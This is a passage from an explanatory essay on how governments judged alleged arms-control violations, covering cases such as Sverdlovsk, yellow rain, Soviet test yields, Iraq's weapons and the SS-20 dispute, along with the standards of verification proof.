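American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and a visit by the defence minister, according to the National Security Archive. Roadblocks would be likely in any serious outbreak, but decontamination trucks around a military compound were harder to explain if the outbreak had started elsewhere. The American conclusion in 1980, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, was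 that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The explanation was reasonable because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock, and the city had put up posters warning against uninspected meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented this account to American scientists, describing 79 patients infected through the gut and 17 through the skin. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), some American allies and independent experts had also called Washington's case thin.

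Bad meat would have infected people wherever it was sold, mostly in the gut, whereas spores from Compound 19 would have infected the lungs of people downwind. Local pathologists had kept notes and tissue from their autopsies, and *New Evidence on the 1979 SOVIET ANTHRAX EPIDEMIC* (Meselson, 1993) reported that these showed infection by inhalation.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) looks for the source of the spores by working out where the victims had been. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the investigators used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives. They then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April.

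Sixty of the 66 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of these 60 lived and normally worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

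Some critics objected that people kept falling ill for weeks after the wind had changed. Meselson and colleagues replied that in monkey experiments, spores had survived in the lungs for many weeks, and some animals had taken as long as 90 days to become ill. They couldn't explain why no victim was younger than 24. But the tainted-meat explanation requires a much larger coincidence, because the meat would have had to reach people and animals along a line that matched the wind on a single day.

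Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's party chief during the 1979 outbreak, acknowledged in May 1992 that the military had caused it. The chairman of a committee Yeltsin had set up on biological and chemical disarmament then publicly doubted this, so the reconstruction, which came 15 years after the outbreak, was still needed.

The reconstruction showed where the spores came from but not what they were for. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the release could have been anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, and officials at the compound said they had been working on a vaccine. The evidence for a large weapons programme came mainly from two senior Soviet scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, who left for the West in 1989 and 1992, and from Russia's admission in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. The American agencies had been right about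 the programme, but the accident from which they inferred it could not have proved it alone.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people bled, vomited and died. The American government attributed more than 6,000 deaths in Laos to these attacks and accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poison to its Laotian and Vietnamese allies.

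At first, the physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A University of Minnesota laboratory found that they carried trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. It later reported the same poisons in other samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had been attacked. American officials argued that these poisons did not occur naturally in the region in such combinations and amounts.

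Other laboratories mostly failed to repeat the findings. US Army chemists and British government scientists tested many samples and did not find the toxins. Canadian researchers found traces in the blood of a few people in Thailand who had not reported an attack, which suggested that mouldy food might be a source. The Minnesota results could not show whether the alleged victims had unusual levels of toxin, because there were too few samples from unaffected villages.

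The yellow spots were full of pollen. In 1983 Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large groups to defecate. The pollen came from local plants that bees visit, and many of the grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. The next year the scientists were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand. In the 1970s, Chinese scientists had investigated a yellow rain in Jiangsu province and also traced it to bees.

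American officials answered that the attackers might have added pollen to help the poison stick or lodge in the lungs. This could explain the pollen in the spots, but not why it was already digested. The explanation also required a complicated manufacturing process for which nobody had separate evidence.

The bee explanation accounts for the spots better than for the refugees' illnesses and deaths. Early interviewers often questioned people whom camp leaders had chosen for their knowledge of attacks. An American government team re-interviewed some witnesses between 1983 and 1985 and could not corroborate many of the stories, partly because witnesses changed their accounts or had only heard about the attacks from others. The original death toll is therefore unreliable, but this does not prove that nobody attacked the Hmong with chemicals. Their villages were certainly under military attack,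 and some investigators have suggested that tear gas or another ordinary chemical agent caused some of the symptoms.

The United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, who reviewed declassified American records in 2007, argued that the refugee accounts, medical reports and intelligence taken together fit deliberate attacks better than the bee theory did. Critics reply that much of this evidence depends on the same refugee accounts, so it shares their weaknesses. After more than 40 years, nobody has produced a munition containing the toxin, and no Soviet or Laotian document confirms its use. The claim that the yellow spots were a toxin weapon is therefore very poorly supported, but whether soldiers ever used some chemical remains an open question.

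### Soviet tests under the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it at first, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976. American seismologists measured Soviet tests from abroad and estimated their yield from the strength of the seismic waves. Some estimates were well above 150 kilotons.

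The conversion depends on the rock. Under the Nevada test site, warm and partly molten rock absorbs much of the energy in the waves. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves much better. An explosion of the same size therefore looks larger when it happens at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists have since fitted separate formulas for the two sites. In a widely used pair, *m* is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

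Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, log₁₀ *Y* is 2.176. At Semipalatinsk the test would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula to convert this back would calculate (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.67, and 10 to that power is roughly 470 kilotons. The table gives the results for three sizes of test:

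| True yield (kilotons) | Magnitude in Nevada | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Yield if an analyst applies the Nevada formula to the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.30 | 5.72 | about 170 |
| 100 | 5.54 | 5.95 | about 320 |
| 150 | 5.68 | 6.08 | about 470 |

With the wrong formula, every Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation. American analysts knew the geology was different and subtracted a correction from the magnitude, but they disagreed about how large it should be. The formulas imply that the right correction near the limit was about 0.4 magnitude units. If an analyst subtracted only 0.2, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still look like one of about 260 kilotons.

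In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet government replied that it had kept to the limit. It could have supported this by publishing the yields of some past tests and details of the rock. The treaty provided for an exchange of this kind of information, but only after ratification, and American officials were reluctant to ratify a treaty they thought they could not verify.

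Random error also made individual tests look suspicious. Officials usually described the uncertainty as a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would nearly always produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the Soviet Union had tested repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half the estimates would have been above the limit and roughly one in 40 would have been above 300. A fair check had to consider the whole pattern of estimates, because anyone looking only at the highest ones would have found apparent violations.

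In 1986 the CIA changed its method of estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, which lowered its estimates for large tests by about 20 per cent. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that the estimates for Soviet tests were all within the range expected if none had exceeded 150 kilotons. It also cited statistical studies of all the tests, which had concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty.

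That summer the two governments tried to settle the calibration directly, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests on site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments recorded how fast it shortened. The speed of the shock wave near the explosion depends mainly on the bomb's yield and the surrounding rock, so scientists could estimate the yield without distant seismometers.

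The two governments had agreed that both tests would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet test had a magnitude of about 6.0, which corresponds to about 117 kilotons by the Semipalatinsk formula and 370 by the Nevada formula. A single test could not calibrate every part of the site, but in 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for many older explosions there, and these supported the same correction.

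The experiment came more than four years after the "likely violation" finding and did not measure the tests that had prompted the accusation. A few of those tests may have gone slightly over the limit, but the two sides had agreed in advance that one or two small, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. There is no good evidence of the larger pattern of violations that the finding suggested. In 1990 the two sides signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements of large tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

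### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq said it had done only a little defensive research on biological agents. Inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) suspected it had done more, but for several years they found no weapon to prove it.

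The best evidence came from trade records. Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in a short period around 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing hospital patients. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the medium spoils after several years. Much of it also arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals use small packages that they can finish soon after opening.

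Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes of Iraq's growth medium, which left some 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it in 1991. It produced supporting documents, some of which inspectors judged to be forgeries. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had not explained what it did with the medium, and that the only plausible use was to make biological weapons agents.

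On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, though it still denied putting them in weapons. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and it handed over a large collection of documents. The inspectors had therefore used an argument based on quantities to obtain the first admission before Kamel defected, about four years after Iraq's original denial.

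Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the war, a claim that turned out to be largely correct. American and British officials later cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide, but gave this part of his testimony little weight.

### Iraq's missing weapons

When UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, Iraq's accounts of its weapons programmes still had many gaps. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept few reliable records, so it could not prove that missing anthrax or nerve agent no longer existed. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of American intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

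The US judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq would use them as rotors in centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same 81-millimetre diameter as rockets that Iraq already made, and the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought their walls were too thick for a good rotor. Iraq had tried to conceal the purchases, but UN sanctions banned it from importing such tubes, so it would have had to conceal them for either use.

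Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He showed satellite photographs of what he said were chemical weapons bunkers with a decontamination truck nearby, played intercepted conversations, and said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents. He gave what he called a conservative estimate that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges or rockets, but argued that the tubes were far more precise than a rocket needed.

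UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could check some of these claims. Hans Blix, who now led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council on 14 February that the activity in Powell's photographs could have been routine. He also warned against assuming that weapons existed because Iraq had not accounted for them, although he did not rule out that they did. On 7 March the IAEA reported that the tubes were probably for rockets and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. By the time the United States and its allies invaded later that month, the inspectors had carried out more than 700 inspections without finding an active weapons programme.

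The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its conclusions in September 2004 in a report by Charles Duelfer. The report found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003, apart from a small number of old, abandoned chemical shells. The tubes, it concluded, were most likely for rockets. Duelfer also found that Saddam wanted to be able to restart the programmes after sanctions ended, so the accusation about his intentions was more accurate than the one about his weapons. Settling the matter took about two years, but as Koch and colleagues point out, full information came only as a result of war.

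A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated why the intelligence had been so wrong. Its report, published in March 2005, found several separate failures:

- Most of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts treated reports that repeated his claims as if they were well established.
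- Analysts thought they saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002. Part of the apparent increase came from American satellites photographing those sites more often.
- The trucks that analysts took for decontamination vehicles also had ordinary uses, including fighting fires.
- Army rocket specialists wrongly advised that the aluminium tubes were poorly suited to rockets, and the CIA gave too little weight to the Energy Department's objections.

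The commission found that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq had no weapons, when they should have looked for evidence that it did. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, though it noted that the general expectation of war did not encourage doubt. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report does not settle whether they exaggerated it in public.

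### What separated the sound inferences from the unsound ones

| Accusation | Main evidence | Innocent explanation | What settled the matter | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty | Location, direction and tilt | Tracking objects in space | Soviet admission and internal papers | 6 years | Right about the location; no good evidence of a national missile defence |
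| Military anthrax release at Sverdlovsk | Roadblocks, trucks and reports of an accident | Tainted meat | Yeltsin's statement, autopsies and a map of victims | 13 to 15 years | Right |
| Toxin attacks with yellow rain | Refugee accounts and one laboratory's results | Bee droppings and natural toxins | Pollen analysis settled the origin of the spots | 2 years for the bee explanation; the rest remains disputed | Toxin claim very poorly supported |
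| Soviet tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic magnitudes | Different rock at the Soviet site | Calibration and the Joint Verification Experiment | More than 4 years | Not supported |
| Iraqi biological programme, 1991–95 | Imports of growth medium | Hospital use | Iraqi admission, then Kamel's defection | About 4 years | Right |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002–03 | Gaps in accounts, tubes and a defector | Unrecorded destruction and rockets | Search after the invasion | About 2 years | Wrong about weapons |

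The best inferences used evidence that would have been very unlikely if the innocent explanation were true (in Bayesian terms, evidence with a high likelihood ratio). A hospital system had no use for 39 tonnes of growth medium, and tainted meat would not have caused anthrax cases that followed the wind at Sverdlovsk. The missing anthrax in 2002 was much weaker evidence, because Iraq's accounts would have had the same gap whether it had hidden the anthrax or poured it away without keeping records. Both Iraqi cases involved growth medium, but inspectors in 1995 were asking what Iraq had already done with it, and the answer didn't show what Iraq possessed eight years later.

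Analysts also needed to know what to expect from a country that was complying. They could compare the radar at Krasnoyarsk with other Soviet radars, and they had figures for ordinary hospital demand in Iraq. In two other cases they had careful measurements but no adequate baseline. The yellow rain accusation began without enough samples from places where nobody had reported an attack, and analysts estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests had no agreed calibration for the test site.

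At Sverdlovsk, the autopsies, the dead livestock and the airport's weather records came from separate sources, and no single mistake or liar could have produced all three. Curveball's story had no comparable support, no matter how many reports repeated it.

Lies and secrecy were not reliable signs of guilt. The Soviet government lied about Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk, but it also withheld test yields that would have helped to clear it. Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had a biological programme to hide and continued to do so when it no longer had weapons. Its lies before 1995 justified starting with more suspicion in 2002, but that suspicion also led analysts to read ambiguous trucks and tubes as new confirmation, so they in effect counted the old lies more than once.

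The sceptics were not always right either. Meselson's explanation of the yellow spots has held up well, but he found the tainted-meat story plausible until he could examine the evidence in Sverdlovsk. SIPRI warned in 1985 that states and individuals tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already believe. The researchers at Sverdlovsk were well protected against this because the weather records already existed, so they could not change the wind data to fit a theory.

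## What counts as proof for a government and its legislature?

Governments usually have to decide whether to sign, keep or leave a treaty with the evidence they have at the time, whereas the investigators at Sverdlovsk had 15 years to collect theirs. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so presidents have had to explain to the Senate how much cheating might go undetected under a treaty and why the country could tolerate it.

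### Adequate or effective?

From Kennedy to Carter, American officials mostly called verification "adequate" if it would let them discover militarily significant cheating in time to respond. This standard tolerated some undetected cheating. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), the Carter administration conceded to senators that it might miss some violations, but maintained that it would discover any large enough to change the nuclear balance. On SALT II, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also warned that American reconnaissance could not provide absolute certainty.

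The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), another paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes this as a stricter test that put more weight on on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, promised in 1981 to seek provisions that would make ambiguous situations less likely. In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that strict compliance with every provision was fundamental and that his administration "will not accept anything less". Both statements appear in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991).

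"Effective" later came to mean something closer to "adequate". According to a White House summary of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, now in the Reagan Library, the United States would be able to assess compliance early enough to compensate for any risk from a violation. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, told senators in 1988 that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This was still slightly stricter than "adequate", because the response had to deny that benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of small violations.

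An invented example shows how the standards differ. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missiles, and one side secretly adds 10 a year. American planners think 100 extra missiles would change the military balance, and they would need three years to respond. To meet the adequate standard, they have to discover the cheating by the end of the seventh year. If they have a 20 per cent chance of noticing it in any one year, and the years are independent, their chance of noticing it by then is

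1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.79

Under a rule of strict compliance, even the first 10 missiles matter, so a 20 per cent chance of finding them is a serious weakness in the treaty. American intelligence agencies would have described that chance as "low confidence", a label that covered anything from 10 to 50 per cent. Monitoring that looks poor against one year's cheating looks fairly good over seven years. But if the other side has found a reliable hiding place, the chances of detection in different years are not independent, and seven years of searching may be little better than one.

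SIPRI's 1985 study traced the dispute to military doctrine. People who thought a few extra missiles made no difference to two huge arsenals were content with adequate verification, while people who saw value in even a small lead wanted more. SIPRI sided with the first group, arguing that a system designed to catch every violation would produce so many suspicions that confidence in the treaty would collapse.

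O'Neill, a political scientist, had a different objection to the Reagan administration's emphasis on avoiding ambiguity. He showed that a better monitoring system can leave officials less sure about what they have found. Suppose a system flags 60 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent cases, and the other state has a 40 per cent chance of cheating. After a warning, the probability of a violation is 80 per cent. A better system flags 90 per cent of violations with the same false-alarm rate, and the greater risk of exposure reduces the chance of cheating to 10 per cent. After a warning, the probability of a violation is then 50 per cent, which is the greatest possible uncertainty, even though the better system has prevented three-quarters of the cheating.

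### How compliance reports are made and graded

American law requires the president to report to Congress each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. According to the U.S. Department of State (2024), its arms control bureau leads the work and the intelligence agencies supply the factual evidence. The department consults the secretary of defense, and the director of national intelligence has to concur. Intelligence analysts may be able to establish which way a radar faces, but lawyers and policy officials have to decide whether an unfinished radar breaks a treaty.

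The reports express their conclusions in graded phrases. Their rough meanings are as follows:

| Phrase | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The evidence establishes a breach | Krasnoyarsk radar, February 1985 |
| Probable or likely violation | A breach is the best explanation, but some doubt remains | Soviet nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, January 1984 |
| Ambiguous situation | The evidence does not allow a conclusion either way | Rapid reloading of Soviet missile-defence launchers, 1985 |
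| Concern | An activity looks suspicious, but there is no finding of a breach | Chinese nuclear testing, 2020 |

None of these phrases has a published probability, and it is hard to say how "probable" differs from "likely". They also describe how sure officials are of a violation, rather than how serious it is. For example, the Reagan administration found the Soviet Union in violation of the 1963 test ban because radioactive dust from some underground tests had drifted beyond Soviet borders. The finding received the firmest grade, although the dust gave Moscow no obvious military advantage. When the Senate considered the START treaty in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee asked for a separate report on the military significance of violations.

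Reagan's first report, in January 1984, covered seven issues, all about the Soviet Union. It found outright violations of the agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and these findings included the accusation about yellow rain, an alleged toxin weapon. It stated the charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar's location with slightly less certainty. That charge proved right, while the yellow rain accusation remains very poorly supported. The report's level of certainty was therefore a poor guide to which accusations would hold up.

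Politicians also tended to drop the qualifications when they repeated the findings. The 1984 report called the deployment of SS-16 mobile missiles at the Plesetsk test range a probable violation. A senator who had one of Reagan's reports printed in the Congressional Record added his own list of Soviet violations. It included the covert deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16s at Plesetsk, without the word "probable".

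The latest available edition, the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), is much broader. It runs to 51 pages and covers the United States' own compliance before turning to other countries, including Burma and North Korea. The wording still varies with the evidence. In 2023 the department found that Russia was violating New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces, by refusing inspections, a fact that was easy to establish. But it could not determine whether Russia had stayed below the treaty's limit on deployed warheads, partly because there had been no inspections.

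The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department's 2020 report for giving little public evidence for its conclusions. The department assessed that Russia had conducted nuclear experiments that released nuclear energy, but said that the United States did not know how many of a certain kind, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. On China, it said only that some activities raised concern and that the United States could not "rule out" tests inconsistent with China's moratorium. It left the details of both cases to a classified annex. In 2026, American officials accused China more directly. The Federation also accused the Trump administration of using the 2020 report to justify leaving treaties, although it agreed that Russia had probably violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

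The criticism of the wording on China is persuasive, because "cannot rule out" is as vague as "possible" and gives readers almost nothing to judge. The department argues in its defence that publishing evidence can expose how the United States obtained it. The U.S. Department of State (2023) says its report includes as much information as possible at the unclassified level. This works better for Congress than for everyone else, because members can read the classified annex. SIPRI complained in 1985 that too much secrecy left the public to judge compliance from leaks and guesswork.

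### How many SS-20s?

When the Senate considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1988, it faced a dispute over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the previous December, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet one was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. The Soviet Union declared 650 of them, but some American intelligence suggested that it had many more.

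| Source | Number of SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| CIA | Unpublished, but closer to the Soviet figure than the DIA's |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to Senator Jesse Helms | Up to about 950 |
| DIA, according to unnamed sources | About 1,000 |

The CIA comparison and the highest figure come from the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*. Helms, a Republican who opposed the treaty, gave his lower version of the DIA estimate in a press report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. He said the Soviet Union could have up to 300 more missiles than it had declared, asked why the CIA and the State Department accepted the Soviet figure when the DIA did not, and suggested that someone had "cooked" the books.

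The agencies could disagree this much because satellites could not see most of the missiles. Dewey had noted before the treaty that satellites counted missile canisters and the garages that housed them, and that estimates of spare missiles ran from one to five per launcher. With the roughly 440 launchers that Americans then believed existed, that range meant a total of 880 to 2,640 missiles, including spares. In November 1987 the House Intelligence Committee also warned of gaps in American surveillance of stored missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*.

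At the first hearing, Helms handed Secretary of State George Shultz a classified document and said it showed the Soviets were cheating, according to Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle*. Helms then asked Reagan to suspend the debate until the agencies had settled their dispute. He worried that other agencies would water down the DIA's figure, which was still a draft. The Senate continued the debate but summoned CIA director William Webster to answer the charge in secret.

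Webster's staff expected an argument about the agency's honesty as well as about missiles. A file they prepared for him, the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), includes a 1985 letter from Helms asking whether the CIA had a "pro-Soviet bias" and whether it was changing its seismic methods to make Soviet test-ban violations disappear. The changes in method turned out to be justified. Despite its title, the released file contains no estimate of SS-20 production, and the agency has withheld some of its pages.

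The Senate gave most of the detailed work to its intelligence committee. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989) says that the committee held 15 closed hearings, reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents and wrote a classified report of 350 pages. It asked the Defense Department how much cheating would be militarily significant, and asked intelligence witnesses what the Soviet Union might gain by it. The committee's public account does not say how many SS-20s it thought existed. It describes changes that would make the exact number less important:

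- The administration promised to pay for better intelligence collection.
- The two governments clarified which missiles the treaty banned.
- American inspectors gained a clear right to inspect SS-25 missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk. The SS-25 was a permitted intercontinental missile, but it resembled the SS-20 closely enough to provide cover for one.

Disagreement over Votkinsk nearly delayed the treaty. In May the committee's Democratic chairman, David Boren, and its senior Republican, William Cohen, said they would recommend postponing the Senate debate until Moscow settled a dispute over inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Senators and administration officials then drafted the American negotiating statement together, and the Soviet Union agreed to the clarification.

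Supporters also argued that hidden missiles would lose their value. Edward Rowny, another of Reagan's advisers, told senators that because the treaty banned test flights, the Soviets could not stay confident for more than a few years that hidden missiles would work. A complete ban also made later evidence easier to interpret, because a single SS-20 seen after the deadline was enough to show a violation. Under a limit of 650, the United States would have had to know about all the others too.

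How much hidden missiles would matter depended on whether they were compared with the whole Soviet arsenal or with American missiles of the same kind. If the Soviet Union had concealed 350 SS-20s, they could have carried 1,050 warheads. General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, estimated that the 1,550 or so warheads Moscow was giving up were only about 3 per cent of its total. On that estimate, the concealed warheads would have been about 2 per cent. But the United States was giving up all its missiles of this kind, so the same 350 would have given Moscow a monopoly. Rogers opposed the treaty, mainly because NATO would lose missiles that could strike Soviet territory.

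On 20 May the Senate voted 87 to 10 to set aside a proposal to delay the treaty until the president certified Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban (Voteview, 1988). The alleged violation was drifting radioactive dust, so the proposal would have demanded strict compliance with an unrelated treaty. Five days later the Senate voted 89 to 9 against an amendment from Helms that would have allowed withdrawal if either side had supplied false or misleading information (Voteview, 1988). On 27 May the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5.

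The Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019). This confirmed that the declared missiles existed, but could not show that there were no others. O'Neill notes that in 1990 some American sources still worried that the Soviet inventory did not match the CIA's records of production. Nobody is known to have found a hidden stock of SS-20s since, even after the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its officials began to talk. This is good evidence against a hidden stock of 300 or more, but weaker evidence against a few.

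The Soviet data did leave out some SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty also banned. Moscow had transferred them to several allies before signing and had not told the American negotiators. East Germany revealed in 1990 that it had some. There were only a few dozen, and the countries that held them eventually destroyed them. Helms had been right that a Soviet declaration could mislead, but his evidence concerned a different missile and a far larger number.

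### Three inspections or seven

Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, argues that measurements alone cannot determine how much verification is enough. As Daley summarises her argument, technical evidence limits the reasonable answers, and political leaders choose among them by deciding how much risk to accept. The 1963 dispute over whether to have three or seven inspections a year is an example.

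Suppose seismometers left 70 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. If the Soviets held a single secret test, the inspectors would have about a 4 per cent chance of visiting its site with three inspections and a 10 per cent chance with seven. If the Soviets held five secret tests in a year, the chance of visiting at least one site would be 20 per cent with three inspections and 42 per cent with seven. Inspectors could improve these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but no such calculation can establish how high the chance needs to be.

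The bargaining also had little to do with such calculations. Washington had asked for as many as 20 inspections in 1961. Khrushchev said he had offered two or three because an American negotiator had told a Soviet one that a few would satisfy Washington. The American denied saying this. However, Washington came down from 20 to seven partly because better seismology had reduced the number of earthquakes that might look like explosions.

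Opponents of a test ban could use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard of proof. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces weaker seismic waves, but nobody knew how practical it would be to hide a test this way. Critics stressed the assumptions that made it look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Neither side could determine from these technical claims how much risk was acceptable.

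The INF Treaty gives Gallagher more support. In August 1987 the Reagan administration dropped its demands for short-notice inspections at every relevant site and for continuous monitoring of missile factories, although the final treaty restored monitoring at one factory on each side. The administration still called the result effective. Party politics also helped the treaty. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), Republicans wanted a treaty to show that Reagan's military build-up had worked, and Democrats wanted the treaty without giving Republicans the credit. Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat, argued that nobody would believe the Soviets had fooled such an anti-Communist president. His argument relied on Reagan's reputation and gave senators no new information about SS-20s.

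SIPRI goes further than Gallagher, claiming that Nixon, Ford and Carter reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements and that Reagan then rejected the agreements on the same evidence. This is somewhat unfair to Reagan, because two of his administration's main charges concerned the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25 missile, which both came to light in 1983.

### Do lenient standards reward cheating?

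The Heritage Foundation's two papers argue that a government that overlooks small violations will get more of them. The 1978 paper warned that many small breaches could together change the military balance. Dewey wrote that the negotiators of the 1970s had assumed the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating and that hidden advantages would be too small to matter. He thought the SS-25 and the Krasnoyarsk radar had proved them wrong, and that Moscow had faced almost no consequences for either.

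The radar is good evidence for this view, since Soviet officials had counted on a mild American response. If they had expected a stronger one, they might have chosen the permitted site despite its cost.

The older cases in the 1978 paper are less convincing:

- In 1973 American intelligence noticed about 150 new silos in Soviet missile fields. Moscow said they were launch control centres, and by 1977 the United States had concluded that this was how the Soviets were using them.
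- In 1976 the Soviets were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted it, agreed to hold back new missile submarines until they had finished, and then did finish.
- The SS-19 missile had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced. The United States had said it would regard such an increase as excessive, but the Soviet Union had never agreed.

The United States could already see how large the SS-19 was, so stricter verification would not have prevented it. The problem was the agreement's wording, which limited the growth of a silo's dimensions to 10 to 15 per cent. A silo that grows by 15 per cent in both length and diameter has about 52 per cent more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II later set limits on the missiles themselves.

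A government that adopts a lenient standard of detection, accepting that it will miss some small violations, can still impose serious penalties for those it finds. At Krasnoyarsk, the monitoring met the standard of adequacy because American intelligence found the radar years before it could have operated, but getting Moscow to dismantle it was slow.

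## What does it take to convince allies and neutral states?

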